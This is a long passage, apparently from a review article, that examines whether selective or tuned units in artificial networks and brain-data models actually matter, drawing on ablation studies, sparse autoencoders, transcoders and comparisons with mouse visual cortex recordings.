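If networks can do without selective units, why do they develop them? Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied this question in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They tracked selectivity in ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, as it learned to classify ImageNet photographs. The network has four successive modules of several layers each. Average selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch (one pass through the training data). Over the next few epochs, it fell in the first three modules but stayed high in the last.

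At different points in training, the researchers removed units from one module at a time, starting with the most selective, and compared the damage with the damage from removing units in random order. In the first and third modules, removing selective units did more damage in the early epochs than later, and this trend was less clear in the second module. Even in the early epochs, random removal did more damage than removing the most selective units first in these three modules. Removing the most selective units first did more damage only in the last module.

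Ranadive and colleagues then applied the selectivity penalty to the first three modules. A strong penalty from the start of training made the network much less accurate, but the same penalty had little effect if it began after the first epoch. If the researchers removed an early penalty after a few epochs, the network took more than 20 further epochs to recover. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs did not improve learning.

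The researchers suggest that a network behaves almost linearly at the beginning of training, so later layers can pick up class signals directly from early layers as a crude shortcut. The selective units in the early layers of the finished network would then be remnants of this phase. The researchers present the shortcut as speculation, and they studied only one combination of architecture and dataset. If this explanation is right, tuning in a trained network may partly reflect what was useful at the start of training, and measuring the finished network's tuning could not reveal this.

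### How pooling layers can reverse the relation

Amjad and colleagues replied that the negative correlation could come from comparing units in different layers. They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 100 units on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, and networks with four hidden layers on CIFAR-10. They trained 35 to 50 copies of each. Because redundancy can hide the effect of removing a single unit, they removed units cumulatively, starting from either the top or the bottom of a ranking.

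When all the units of the digit network were ranked together by mutual information, removing the lowest-ranked units did more damage than removing units at random. The difference was large in networks trained with dropout, which silences random units during training. Uninformative units therefore appear to matter more than average.

However, single units tend to score lower in early layers, and nearly all the lowest-scoring units in the dropout networks were in the first layer. Removing these units leaves the second layer without input, whereas many of the second layer's own units are duplicates.

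The relation reversed when Amjad and colleagues ranked the units within each layer separately. In networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs, removing a layer's most informative units generally did more damage than random removal, and removing the least informative did less. Kullback-Leibler selectivity gave similar results, except that removing the least selective units from the second layer of the clothing network did more damage than random removal.

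This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data. Suppose three units in the first layer carry 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 bits about the class, and removing them lowers accuracy by 6, 7 and 8 percentage points respectively. Three units in the second layer carry 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 bits, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1, 2 and 3 points. The rank correlation between information and accuracy loss is 1 within each layer but −0.54 across all six units.

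Simpson's paradox can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also computed the correlation for each layer separately. In their CIFAR-10 network it was negative in the early layers and absent in the later ones. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues found no clear relation in their own networks when they trained them with batch normalisation and dropout, or in networks with sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. They suspect that combining batch normalisation with dropout makes deeper layers more redundant, so that it matters less which units one removes.

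The results from ResNet-50 are also hard to explain by pooling. Ranadive and colleagues pooled layers to some extent, because each module contains several. In the first module, the earlier layers were more selective than the later ones. If earlier layers matter more, pooling should have made selective units in that module look more important, but removing them did less damage than removing random units.

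### Two identical units, and an exclusive-or

Even within one layer, a unit's mutual information with a variable does not reflect what the other units encode. Amjad and colleagues give two extreme examples. In the first, two units are both highly informative about the class but always have the same output, so one is redundant. In the second, two on-off units are each independent of the class, but together they determine it, because the class is their exclusive-or (it depends on whether exactly one of them is on).

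Suppose a network has two copies of the earlier unit A, which is on in 80% of running windows and 20% of still ones, in a session where the animal runs half the time. Each copy carries 0.278 bits about running, and so do the two together. If the network outputs "running" whenever the sum of the two units exceeds 0.5, it is right 80% of the time. Removing one copy changes no outputs, because the sum is still 1 whenever the other copy is on. Removing both makes the network always output "still", which is right 50% of the time.

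The result depends on both the network's threshold and the units. With a threshold of 1.5, the network needs both copies to be on, so removing either one does as much damage as removing both. The information is just as redundant as before, and doubling the remaining copy's outgoing weight would repair the damage, but ablation leaves that weight unchanged.

The earlier example of synergy, in which a mouse turns right when two units differ and left when they agree, is an exclusive-or. If all four combinations are equally common, each unit alone carries 0 bits about the turn, but the two together carry the full 1 bit. A network that computes the exclusive-or always predicts the turn correctly. If we set one unit to zero, the network predicts a right turn whenever the other is on, and its predictions are correct only half the time.

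| Pair of units | Information in each (bits) | Information in both (bits) | Accuracy with both | Accuracy with one removed | Accuracy with both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, threshold 0.5 | 0.278 | 0.278 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Identical, threshold 1.5 | 0.278 | 0.278 | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Ranking units by mutual information would put the identical units near the top and the exclusive-or units at the bottom. Ranking them by the effect of ablating each unit alone would reverse that order if the threshold is 0.5.

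Real layers show milder versions of both cases. In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, which has 500 units, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the most informative units before the network could no longer classify, although 100 of those were enough for full accuracy. In the third layer, only about 70 of 250 units were active, and the network performed almost as well with just these units but failed without them. Units in the first layer varied a lot but carried little information about the class, and ranking them by mutual information did only slightly better than chance, which the researchers attribute to synergy. The same score can therefore be a good guide to importance in one layer and a poor one in another layer of the same network.

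Amjad and colleagues also point out a weakness of Kullback-Leibler selectivity, which scores each unit by its best class. If one of eight grating directions is especially easy to recognise, it may be the best class for every unit. A network reduced to its top-ranked units could then detect that direction but fail to tell the other seven apart.

### Overall accuracy and single classes

Morcos and colleagues measured damage over all classes at once, which can hide a large effect on one class. Zhou and colleagues (2018) measured the effect on each class separately in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, using pictures of places. For each kind of place, they removed the ten units in the fifth convolutional layer that were most informative about it. Amjad and colleagues report that the network's probability of detecting that kind of place fell by more than 40% on average, although removing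 single units had little effect on overall accuracy.

The two findings are compatible because a large loss of accuracy on one class has little effect on the average over many classes. With 100 equally common classes, losing 40 percentage points of accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.4 points. Leavitt and Morcos add that accuracy on other classes often rose in Zhou's experiments, which can cancel even this small loss. They also note that the class that lost accuracy was not always the one the unit was selective for. Selectivity can therefore indicate that a unit matters without reliably showing what it matters for.

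Other studies of particular abilities gave mixed results. In language models, Dalvi and colleagues (2019) ranked units by their weight in a probe for a linguistic property. Removing the highest-ranked units harmed the tagging of words by grammatical role or meaning more than removing the same number of the lowest-ranked. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the well-known sentiment neuron and saw no consistent effect on performance. Ukita (2018) studied units in image networks that were selective for orientation, a property closer to the tuning that visual neuroscientists measure. Removing these units from early layers harmed classification more than removing unselective ones did, but removals from deeper layers had little effect overall.

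Averaging is an even greater problem in a neural foundation model that predicts thousands of recorded neurons. If the model uses a unit's information about grating direction to predict only 50 of 5,000 neurons, removing the unit will barely change the average error, even if the predictions for those 50 become useless.

### Place-like units in networks that recognise objects

Luo, Mok and Love (2024) applied the argument to variables from neuroscience in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*. The hippocampus and nearby areas contain place cells, which fire at particular locations; head-direction cells; and border cells, which fire near walls. Many neuroscientists consider these cells the basis of navigation. Luo and colleagues asked whether cells that meet the same criteria would appear in a network unrelated to navigation.

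In one study, researchers placed a simulated camera at 289 positions in a virtual laboratory, took 24 views from each, and fed the pictures to networks trained to recognise objects. Many units met the usual criteria for place, head-direction or border cells, often for more than one type. A linear regression on the units' activity recovered the camera's position, heading and distance from the nearest wall far better than chance. Even untrained networks with random weights contained such units, and the same kind of decoding worked on them.

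The researchers then ranked the units of each type by how well they met the criteria, excluded the top-ranked ones, and fitted a new regression to the rest. The error hardly changed even when they excluded a large proportion of the units, and excluding the same number at random had a similar effect. Excluding the units with the largest weights in the original regression increased the error more, though the remaining units still carried some spatial information.

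This shows that the spatial information is highly redundant, but not that the tuned units are unimportant to the networks. The researchers removed units only from the input to the regression, let the regression adapt to their absence, and left the networks themselves unchanged. The networks also had no spatial task for the units to contribute to. One reviewer, in comments published with *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, argued that showing that spatial cells have no special role would require disabling the tuned units in a network that navigates. Reviewers also objected that the distinctive walls of a single virtual room might account for much of the tuning, and that the study left out grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations.

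Luo and colleagues replied that they meant their networks as a null hypothesis, not as a model of the brain. They argued that anyone claiming a special role for a cell type should first rule out this null hypothesis. This is convincing as a warning about searches for selective units. If random weights are enough to produce place-like units, finding some in a trained network isn't evidence that training created them, let alone that the network needs them.

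### Ranking units in a network that navigates

*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (Hawes and Nolan, September 2026) reports an experiment much like the one the reviewer asked for. Hawes and Nolan trained simulated agents to run along a track, stop in a short reward zone and then continue to the end. A recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself at every time step, controlled each agent. A cue marked the reward zone on half of the training trials. On the others, the agent had to work out its location by adding up its speed over time, as mice can learn to do.

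The unit-by-unit results come mainly from one representative agent with 512 recurrent units. Hawes and Nolan ranked these units in several ways, including the following:

- **Location correlation** is the correlation between a unit's activity and the agent's position.
- **Component loading** is the unit's contribution to one of the network's principal components, which are the weighted sums of all units that capture most of the variation in activity.
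- **Displacement score** measures influence on behaviour. The researchers stopped one unit from sending signals to other recurrent units, kept its direct connections to the output, and measured how far the most likely stopping place moved.

They then set more and more units to zero in the order of each ranking and counted the rewards the agent still collected.

A unit's influence on stopping did not match how well it tracked location. Units with similar activity along the track, or similar loadings on the leading components, could have very different effects on behaviour. The researchers could shift the stopping place predictably by changing the activity of about ten units, fewer than 2% of the total, if they chose those units by their effect on behaviour. They needed larger groups when they chose units by component loading alone.

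These results are a particular problem for tuning-based searches because the network did use location. Hawes and Nolan held the first two principal components, which together track location, at fixed values. The agent never stopped when the values were typical of places far from the reward, and it stopped all along the track when they were typical of places just before or inside the reward zone. Yet knowing which units correlated most with location was not enough to find the influential ones. All the units were in the same recurrent layer, so the comparison did not mix layers.

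The comparison favours the displacement score, which is itself measured by inactivating units, so it would be surprising if it didn't predict the effect of inactivation. The test isn't entirely circular, because the researchers scored units one at a time at a constant speed and then removed groups of them during the full task. But the displacement score also requires a separate simulation for every unit, whereas a search for tuning takes one pass through the data. It would be fairer to test whether removing tuned units does more damage than removing random ones, and how much more.

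### What remains in dispute

Much of the original disagreement disappears if researchers rank units within a layer, remove them in groups, and measure an output that depends on the variable in question. Zhou's experiment on places comes closest to doing all three, and it found a large effect. A plausible reading is that a group of units informative about a variable often matters to outputs that depend on that variable, even if no single unit is necessary and the average output barely changes.

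It is less clear how general the positive relation within layers is. The evidence comes mainly from small, fully connected ReLU networks, and the relation weakened or disappeared with batch normalisation. In ResNet-50, removing many selective units at once did less damage than random removal in three of the four modules. Averaging over classes does little to explain this result, because removing many selective units should affect many classes. The choice of selectivity score may explain more, since Ranadive and colleagues used the selectivity index, which can rank units very differently from mutual information.

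The sceptics' case is strongest for single units. Two units with equal tuning can have different outgoing weights, and one may have duplicates while the other doesn't, so tuning alone can't determine which matters more. Hawes and Nolan found such differences even in a network that clearly used the variable. Ranking units by tuning may still be a good way to choose a few hundred candidates from tens of thousands, but the evidence gives little reason to trust the order within that list or to assume that the units left out are unimportant.

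## The view that the right units are combinations of neurons

On this view, a network's meaningful features are weighted sums of many units, so scoring one unit at a time will blur or miss most of them. Neuroscientists often find neurons with mixed selectivity, and a network in superposition has too few units to give each feature its own. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to find the combinations, and Freeman and colleagues put one inside a neural foundation model.

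### Why single units would blur features

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks, but cautioned that it is unclear how far this applies to real ones. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Two independent features f₁ and f₂ each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and a single unit has the activity

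h = f₁ − f₂

Positive activity means the first feature is on, and negative activity means the second is. This reading fails only when both are on and cancel out, which happens with probability p². It recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 89% when p is 0.1 and 99% when p is 0.01. The best linear readout recovers only 50%, however rare the features are.

At p = 0.1, the unit carries 0.39 of a possible 0.47 bits about each feature. A search by mutual information would find the unit easily, but the unit blurs the two features and would score equally for both.

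With more features, a search can miss them. Suppose 64 units hold 192 independent features of equal variance, each along a random direction. Each feature accounts for 1/192 of a typical unit's variance, so by the Gaussian formula the unit carries about 0.004 bits of information about that feature. Even the best of the 64 units would typically carry about 0.025 bits, which is below the 0.04-bit minimum that Pospelov and colleagues set for recorded neurons. A weighted sum of the units along the feature's own direction carries about 0.21 bits. The other 191 features still interfere with this sum, but if few features are active at once, a nonlinear readout can remove much of the interference.

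Mixed selectivity alone doesn't prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a network can store two features in two units along directions that are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the units' axes. Both units then respond to both features, even though there are as many units as features and a linear readout recovers each feature exactly. Searching over single units would still be the wrong approach, because separating the features requires combinations of units.

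### Mixed selectivity in brain recordings

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tested whether combinations of units are easier to interpret than single units. For each unit or combination, they took the five images that excited it most and measured how similar those images were, using a network that approximates human judgements of similarity. To find combinations, they grouped images that produced similar patterns of activity and used the centre of each group as a direction.

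In an early layer of an image network, these directions scored higher than the 256 single units. Combinations did better in image-matching tests on recordings from 449 sites in the monkey inferior temporal cortex, which is involved in recognising objects, and on human brain scans. They also did better on recordings from 159 neurons in a monkey face area, although an earlier study had used the same recordings to argue that single neurons there encode separate, interpretable factors.

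The researchers also summed the activity of pairs of units. Most sums were harder to interpret than the more interpretable unit in the pair, but some were easier. They call this synergy, although they measure it by the similarity of images, not by information in bits.

Combinations also beat single units in untrained networks. Even without training, a network tends to give similar images similar activity, so grouping its activity will produce groups of similar images. Part of the advantage in trained networks and brains may have the same cause. Klindt and colleagues did not intervene on any of the combinations, so their results show how easily people can describe the combinations, but not whether the network or brain uses them.

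### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that researchers train on the internal activity of a model while leaving the model itself unchanged. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, recommend a version called TopK. If x is the activity of d units at one moment, the autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

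where z is a list of n features, with n larger than d, and b is a constant list. Each row of the matrix W_enc is a pattern of activity to look for. TopK keeps the k features that match best and sets the others to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds back, and x̂ is the resulting reconstruction. Training adjusts both matrices and b to minimise the squared error, ‖x − x̂‖².

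Older versions keep every feature with a positive value and add a penalty, λ Σ|z|, to the error. The penalty pulls all active features towards zero, and researchers have to adjust λ to get the sparsity they want. TopK avoids both problems. Many features can still "die", meaning they never become active again. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die, compared with 7% in their largest autoencoder, which has 16 million features and was built for GPT-4.

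The autoencoder works best when few features are active together, as the earlier example shows. There, two units represented running speed, pupil size and contrast along directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions and k is 1. If running speed is 2 and the others are 0, the three matches are 2, −1 and −1. TopK keeps the first, and the reconstruction is perfect. If running speed is still 2 but pupil size is 1, the matches become 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the autoencoder underestimates running speed and misses pupil size.

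Training uses no information about stimuli or behaviour, so the features are unlabelled, and researchers still have to search them for tuning as they would search units. The reconstruction also loses information. When Gao and colleagues substituted it for the real activity in GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power.

### A sparse autoencoder inside POYO+

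Freeman and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder on the output of the last attention layer in POYO+, where 64 units combine the recorded brain activity with the task. The autoencoder expanded the 64 units to 192 features. In the best version, 20 features were active at a time and the reconstruction explained 88.5% of the variance. They then inserted the autoencoder between the attention layer and the final linear layer, so every prediction had to pass through the features.

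The analysis used recordings from the primary visual cortex during the presentation of drifting gratings. The gratings moved in eight directions, which the paper calls orientations, and at five temporal frequencies, which set how fast the stripes pass. Tuning breadth is the share of the 40 combinations of direction and frequency to which a unit or feature responded above a threshold.

| Measure | Original model | With the autoencoder |
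|---|---|---|
| Orientation accuracy (chance 12.5%) | about 45% | above 40% |
| Temporal-frequency accuracy (chance 20%) | about 45% | above 40% |
| Running speed, share of variance explained | about 0.57 | about 0.52 |
| Median tuning breadth | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The model thus kept most of its accuracy, while the typical response went from covering 36 of the 40 combinations to covering 16. Groups of features with similar tuning were also easier to recognise. One group of 14 features responded almost only to gratings moving at 270 degrees, while a comparable group of 18 original units responded broadly.

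Some of the narrowing is automatic, because with 20 of 192 features active at a time, the average feature is on only about 10% of the time, whatever it represents. A fairer comparison would include an autoencoder with random directions and the same k. The original units are also an easy baseline to beat. They feed straight into a linear layer, so one could rotate the 64 dimensions and correct for this in the output weights without changing any prediction. Because the linear layer doesn't favour one rotation over another, there is little reason to expect each unit to have a clear meaning.

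### Tuning maps built from the model's predictions

The tuning maps have another limitation. To map a feature, Freeman and colleagues did not sort its activity by the grating that the mouse saw. They used the probabilities that the model assigned to each answer:

M(t, o) = Σₙ P(t | n) P(o | n) wₙ

Here P(t | n) and P(o | n) are the model's probabilities for temporal frequency t and orientation o on trial n, and wₙ grows with the size of the feature's activity on that trial. For the final maps, the researchers averaged activity over trials on which the model gave some orientation or frequency a probability above 0.5.

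Such a map shows what the model tends to predict when the feature is active, which can differ from what the mouse saw. Suppose a feature is active on exactly the 100 trials with a grating at 0 degrees, and the model confidently predicts 0 degrees on 45 of them and 180 degrees on the other 55. The feature is perfectly selective for 0 degrees, but its map peaks at 180. Since the model's accuracy is about 45%, such errors could matter a great deal. The maps are useful for studying how the model reaches its predictions, but showing that a feature is tuned to the stimulus would require the true labels.

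### What the ablations in POYO+ showed

The researchers next set to zero the features mapped to 0 degrees in each of 12 separately trained autoencoders. Accuracy for gratings at 0 degrees fell substantially, while accuracy for the other orientations barely changed. This is direct evidence that the modified model uses those features, since general damage to the model would have lowered accuracy for the other orientations too.

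It is weaker evidence that a search for tuning finds important features. The researchers had chosen the features because they were active when the model answered "0 degrees", so the choice already depended on the output. The features are also only one linear step from the answer. Removing feature j lowers the score for orientation o by exactly

zⱼ (uₒ · dⱼ)

where dⱼ is the feature's direction in W_dec and uₒ contains the output weights for that orientation. One could calculate the effect without an experiment, and it reveals nothing about how earlier layers recognise the orientation. The paper also reports no ablation of equally many random features, or of the original units with the strongest preference for 0 degrees. The second comparison would test directly whether combinations are better targets than units.

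Another ablation concerned cell type. Each recording contained genetically labelled neurons, and the researchers trained a probe to predict from the features which type had produced the activity. The probe could identify two types of inhibitory neuron, SST and VIP cells, even though POYO+ had not been trained to identify them. When the researchers removed the features that most reliably predicted SST cells, the probe's accuracy for SST cells dropped from 73% to 56%, and its accuracy for VIP cells did not change significantly.

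This result shows where the information about cell type is, but not that POYO+ uses it, because the output that changed was the probe's. A test of use would check whether the same ablation changes the model's predictions of gratings or running speed in recordings from SST cells. The remaining accuracy also shows that the features were not fully separate. Freeman and colleagues attribute it to features that carry information about both cell types.

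### When a feature responds to the size of an edit

Instead of mapping a feature's tuning, researchers can remove something from the input and see which features change. In *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) found a serious problem with this method in models of EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. In *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026), linear probes of such models met the criterion for encoding in 89.6% of tests of standard EEG measurements. The question here is whether such a measurement can be attached to particular features.

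Cao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on two EEG foundation models and, for comparison, on an image model that received the EEG as a picture. Using three datasets and three depths in each network gave 27 combinations. They removed the alpha band (8–12 Hz) and measured how much this changed the share of time each feature was active. They compared the average change with that from removing a control band (30–34 Hz).

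Removing alpha changed the features 7.33 times as much, on average, and had the larger effect in all 27 combinations. However, slow rhythms are much stronger than fast ones in EEG, so removing alpha also distorted the signal three to eight times as much. The researchers weakened the larger edit on each trial until both distorted the signal equally. The average ratio of feature changes then fell to 1.42, and only 19 of the 27 combinations still had a ratio above 1. The ratio stayed above 1 in all nine combinations for one EEG model, REVE, but averaged 1.02 for the image model.

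The result also depends on how one measures the size of an edit. When the researchers left the edits at full strength and divided the responses by the spectral energy removed, the average ratio was 0.28, which reverses the conclusion. They also used only one control band, so the remaining difference doesn't show that the features respond to alpha specifically.

The study also did not establish that any single feature represents alpha. In unedited recordings, the features that had responded most selectively to removing alpha correlated only weakly with alpha power. The correlation averaged 0.14 in absolute value, compared with 0.10 for other equally active features, and was negative more often than positive. TopK further complicates the interpretation because it keeps exactly k features active at a time. When one feature switches off, another switches on in its place and may have no relation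 to alpha.

The same confound could affect a search for running-speed features. Removing the most active recorded neurons from POYO+'s input would probably change many features, whether or not those neurons carry information about running. A good control would be to remove different neurons with the same total activity.

### Whether the features belong to the model

A sparse autoencoder always returns features, even if its directions don't match anything the model computes. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder with the correct number of features and sparsity.

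When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. When some were much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types recovered 7–9%. All four still explained about 71% of the variance, but they found almost only the most common features. A good reconstruction, like the 88.5% in POYO+, therefore doesn't guarantee that the features are right, and rare behaviours may be especially easy to miss.

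For a language model, the true features are unknown, so the researchers compared normal autoencoders with ones whose directions or activity patterns they had fixed at random values or kept close to them. The restricted autoencoders did almost as well on the usual tests:

| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| How well a written description predicts a feature's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
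| How well a few features predict a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely editing features changes the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row raises the most doubt about the view, because even a successful intervention did not distinguish learned features from nearly random ones. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, some will lie close to any direction that matters. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports the related problem that automated scores are about the same for random models as for trained ones. Similarly, untrained image networks also contained place-like units.

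### Selective features that hardly matter

Even if a feature is real and selective, the model may not depend on it. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how the language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". He trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on GPT-2's activity at the end of these sentences. For each of the 16 names, at least one feature was strongly active when that person was the recipient and only weakly active when they were the giver.

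Removing one such feature reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.67 logits on average, but only in sentences where that name was the answer. (A logit is the score a model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities.) Removing the 15 most selective features together lowered the average preference from 3.71 to 3.33 logits, and the model still got 98.4% of the answers right.

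Accuracy understates the importance of these features. A loss of 0.67 logits roughly halves the odds of the right name against the wrong one, from about 40 to 1 to about 20 to 1, so the right name remains far more likely. The features contribute to the answer, but the model has enough other information to get it right without them. Much of that information could be in the rest of the activity, since the 15 features accounted for only 31% of its variance.

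The most selective features were not the most influential. Among ten features, the correlation between selectivity and the effect of ablation was −0.56. With so few features, a correlation this large would occur by chance about one time in eleven, and the observed value depends largely on two extreme features. Munigety also measured selectivity as a ratio of average activities, which becomes very large when a feature is almost inactive for the giver. The result gives reason to distrust the selectivity ranking, but it doesn't establish that selectivity is harmful or that the relation is generally negative.

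The features were still strongly active for their names when the sentences were reworded, but removing the features then caused a loss of only 0.42 logits, compared with 0.89 for the original wording in the same set of tests. A feature's tuning can therefore carry over to a new situation better than its influence does. The autoencoder was small and was trained on only 2,000 sentences built from one template, so a better one might have found features with more stable effects.

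### Single units can be as sparse as learned features

A larger challenge to the view is that single units may work just as well as combinations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared units with autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. They ranked both by attribution and measured how many of each they needed to explain the model's preference for the correct verb form. A good set had to preserve this preference when they fixed everything outside it at their mean activations, and destroy the preference when they fixed the set itself the same way.

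About 100 units inside the MLP layers were enough to control the choice of verb, and with about 200 the results were nearly perfect. (A unit counts separately at each position in the sentence.) This was as sparse as the autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured features for two reasons:

- **The choice of units.** Earlier work used the numbers that come out of an MLP layer. Arora and colleagues used the units inside it, just after the nonlinear step, and needed about 100 times fewer. The nonlinear step acts on each of these units separately, which gives the network a reason to align features with them. The outputs of the layer are mixtures of these units.
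- **The attribution method.** The usual method averages gradients over several steps between two inputs. A newer one, which treats the nonlinear parts of the network as linear for the input at hand, found smaller sets of units and needed only one pass.

Changing the strength of a single unit could also have a large effect. For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", it made the model rank the state above its capital in most of the 50 examples.

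Like the study by Han and colleagues, this one selected units by attribution, so it is not evidence that tuning-based searches work. It does show that broad tuning in one part of a network is a poor reason to give up on single units everywhere. The 64 units that Freeman and colleagues expanded resemble a layer's outputs more than the units inside it. Comparing the autoencoder's features with units just after a nonlinear step in POYO+ would be a stronger test of whether the autoencoder was necessary.

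### Transcoder features that turn out to be units

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input rather than to reconstruct activity at a single point. It does this by converting the input into a large set of sparse features, which it uses to make the prediction. Researchers use transcoders to replace hard-to-read layers with features they hope are easier to follow.

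*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 transcoders for language models and found that many features are copies of single neurons. A feature counted as a copy, or "neuron feature", if both the pattern that activates it and the direction it adds to the output closely matched those of one neuron (a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match). These were usually a small share of a transcoder's features, but they were active so often that they made up about half or more of all feature activity in late layers.

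Neuron features, the ones that copy neurons, also seem to be the most reliable. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. In transcoders with 32,000 features, about 9,800 features had a close match in the other transcoder, and 78% of these were neuron features. With a million features, only about 22,000 had a match, and 48% of these were neuron features. Neuron features thus recur in separately trained transcoders, much as Rosetta Neurons recur in separately trained networks, while most other features depend on the starting point.

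Neuron features also accounted for nearly all of the match between the transcoder and the real layer in how small changes in the input affect the output. In an arithmetic task, removing the contributions of features that matched known addition units cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Combinations still represented specific concepts better than single units did. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the best feature and the best unit and looked at the text that activated each most. The text contained the phrase 75.6% of the time for features and almost never for units. In another example, a model represented "red" with three units that each had other meanings, and the transcoder combined units into a cleaner feature for the colour. Units were as easy to interpret as features at their strongest activity, but harder to interpret over the full range.

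That last difference matters for models of brain data. A unit that is easy to interpret at its peak may still be poor at tracking a graded variable such as running speed, where intermediate activity matters as much as the extremes. It is also unclear how well single units work in early layers, because neuron features were much rarer there. The evidence so far supports searching single units first, just after a nonlinear step. It also supports adding combinations if they predict a variable better than the best single units on new recordings and if removing them changes the output more.

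## Models of brain activity: what they encode and what they use

Models of brain data, unlike language and image models, imitate a system with its own mechanisms. A unit tuned to motion direction in such a model may therefore reveal how the model makes its predictions, how the brain processes motion, or both.

### Inside a model of the mouse visual cortex

Bertram and colleagues looked for tuning at every stage of Wang and colleagues' model of the mouse visual cortex. The model's ten-layer convolutional encoder extracts features from the video, and a recurrent module combines them over time before the readout.

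The researchers showed the network 88 short videos adapted from an earlier experiment on mice. Each video showed one of 11 patterns, such as a grating or a field of lines or dots, drifting in one of eight directions. The researchers sampled 2,000 units from each layer they studied, taking 50 from each of 40 feature maps and favouring the most active ones. (Random sampling gave similar results.) They then arranged the units on maps where units lie close together if they respond to the same patterns with a similar time course. They compared these maps with maps of real neurons in the mouse retina and primary visual cortex (V1).

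In a late encoder layer, one group of units was selective for orientation, as many real neurons are. Another group was strongly active throughout every video, whatever its pattern or direction. Neither the retina nor the cortex has a group like this. The cortex contains weakly selective neurons, but they are inhibitory and blend gradually into the selective ones on the map.

The unselective units were an artefact of padding, the values a network fills in beyond the edge of an image so that convolutional filters can be applied there. Padding distorts activity near the borders of a feature map, and the distortion spreads inwards from layer to layer. When the researchers sampled only from the centres of the feature maps, the unselective group disappeared. An attention layer in the recurrent module filters out the artefact. A later convolution brings it back, but the readout avoids it by taking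 values from central positions. Some of the most active units in the encoder therefore probably have little influence on the predictions.

In the recurrent module, the unselective group was gone and many units were selective for direction. This stage also resembled V1 most closely, with an average score of 0.53 on four standard measures of similarity, compared with 0.21 to 0.32 in the encoder, 0.38 in the readout and 0.48 at the output. However, the first encoder layer scored slightly higher than the recurrent module (0.91 versus 0.88) on the measure that compares how activity evolves over time. Bertram and colleagues think the encoder layer's high score is misleading, because stripes drifting across a filter make its activity rise and fall in a regular cycle, which can resemble the brain's dynamics for an unrelated reason.

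The readout units fell into tight clusters, and nearly every cluster contained units from only one feature map. Some clustering is expected because all the units in a feature map share a filter. But units within a feature map responded almost identically, whereas real neurons vary even within one cell type. The map of V1 also has no separate clusters. The output units, which are weighted sums of these readout features, nevertheless formed a continuous map much like V1's.

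The outputs were more realistic in their tuning than in their timing. Wang and colleagues had already shown that the most selective output units had preferred orientations close to those of the real neurons. Bertram and colleagues used their own videos and found about the same range of orientation and direction selectivity in the outputs as with the noise patterns Wang's team had used. But many output units responded briefly and then went quiet, unlike the neurons recorded in V1. A selectivity index can't detect this difference, because it uses each unit's average response and ignores its timing.

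The comparison with real neurons is somewhat loose, because the recordings came from different mice and the researchers rescaled the videos by the factor that made the patterns easiest to tell apart. They also didn't ablate any units, so the maps show what each stage encodes but not which units the predictions depend on.

### How the right tuning can come from the wrong mechanism

Training adjusts a network until its outputs match the recorded responses, but more than one mechanism can produce the same match. Suppose two light detectors sit side by side, and an output unit should respond only to a bar moving right, which passes the left detector first. Here are two ways to build such a unit:

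- **Confirmation.** The unit fires if the right detector is active and the left one was active just before.
- **Veto.** The unit fires if the left detector is active, unless the right one was active just before.

Both units fire for a bar moving right but not for one moving left, so their direction tuning is identical. If we remove the right detector, the first unit stops firing, while the second fires for both directions. We could not determine from tuning curves alone which mechanism a network had learned, or whether the brain used the same one.

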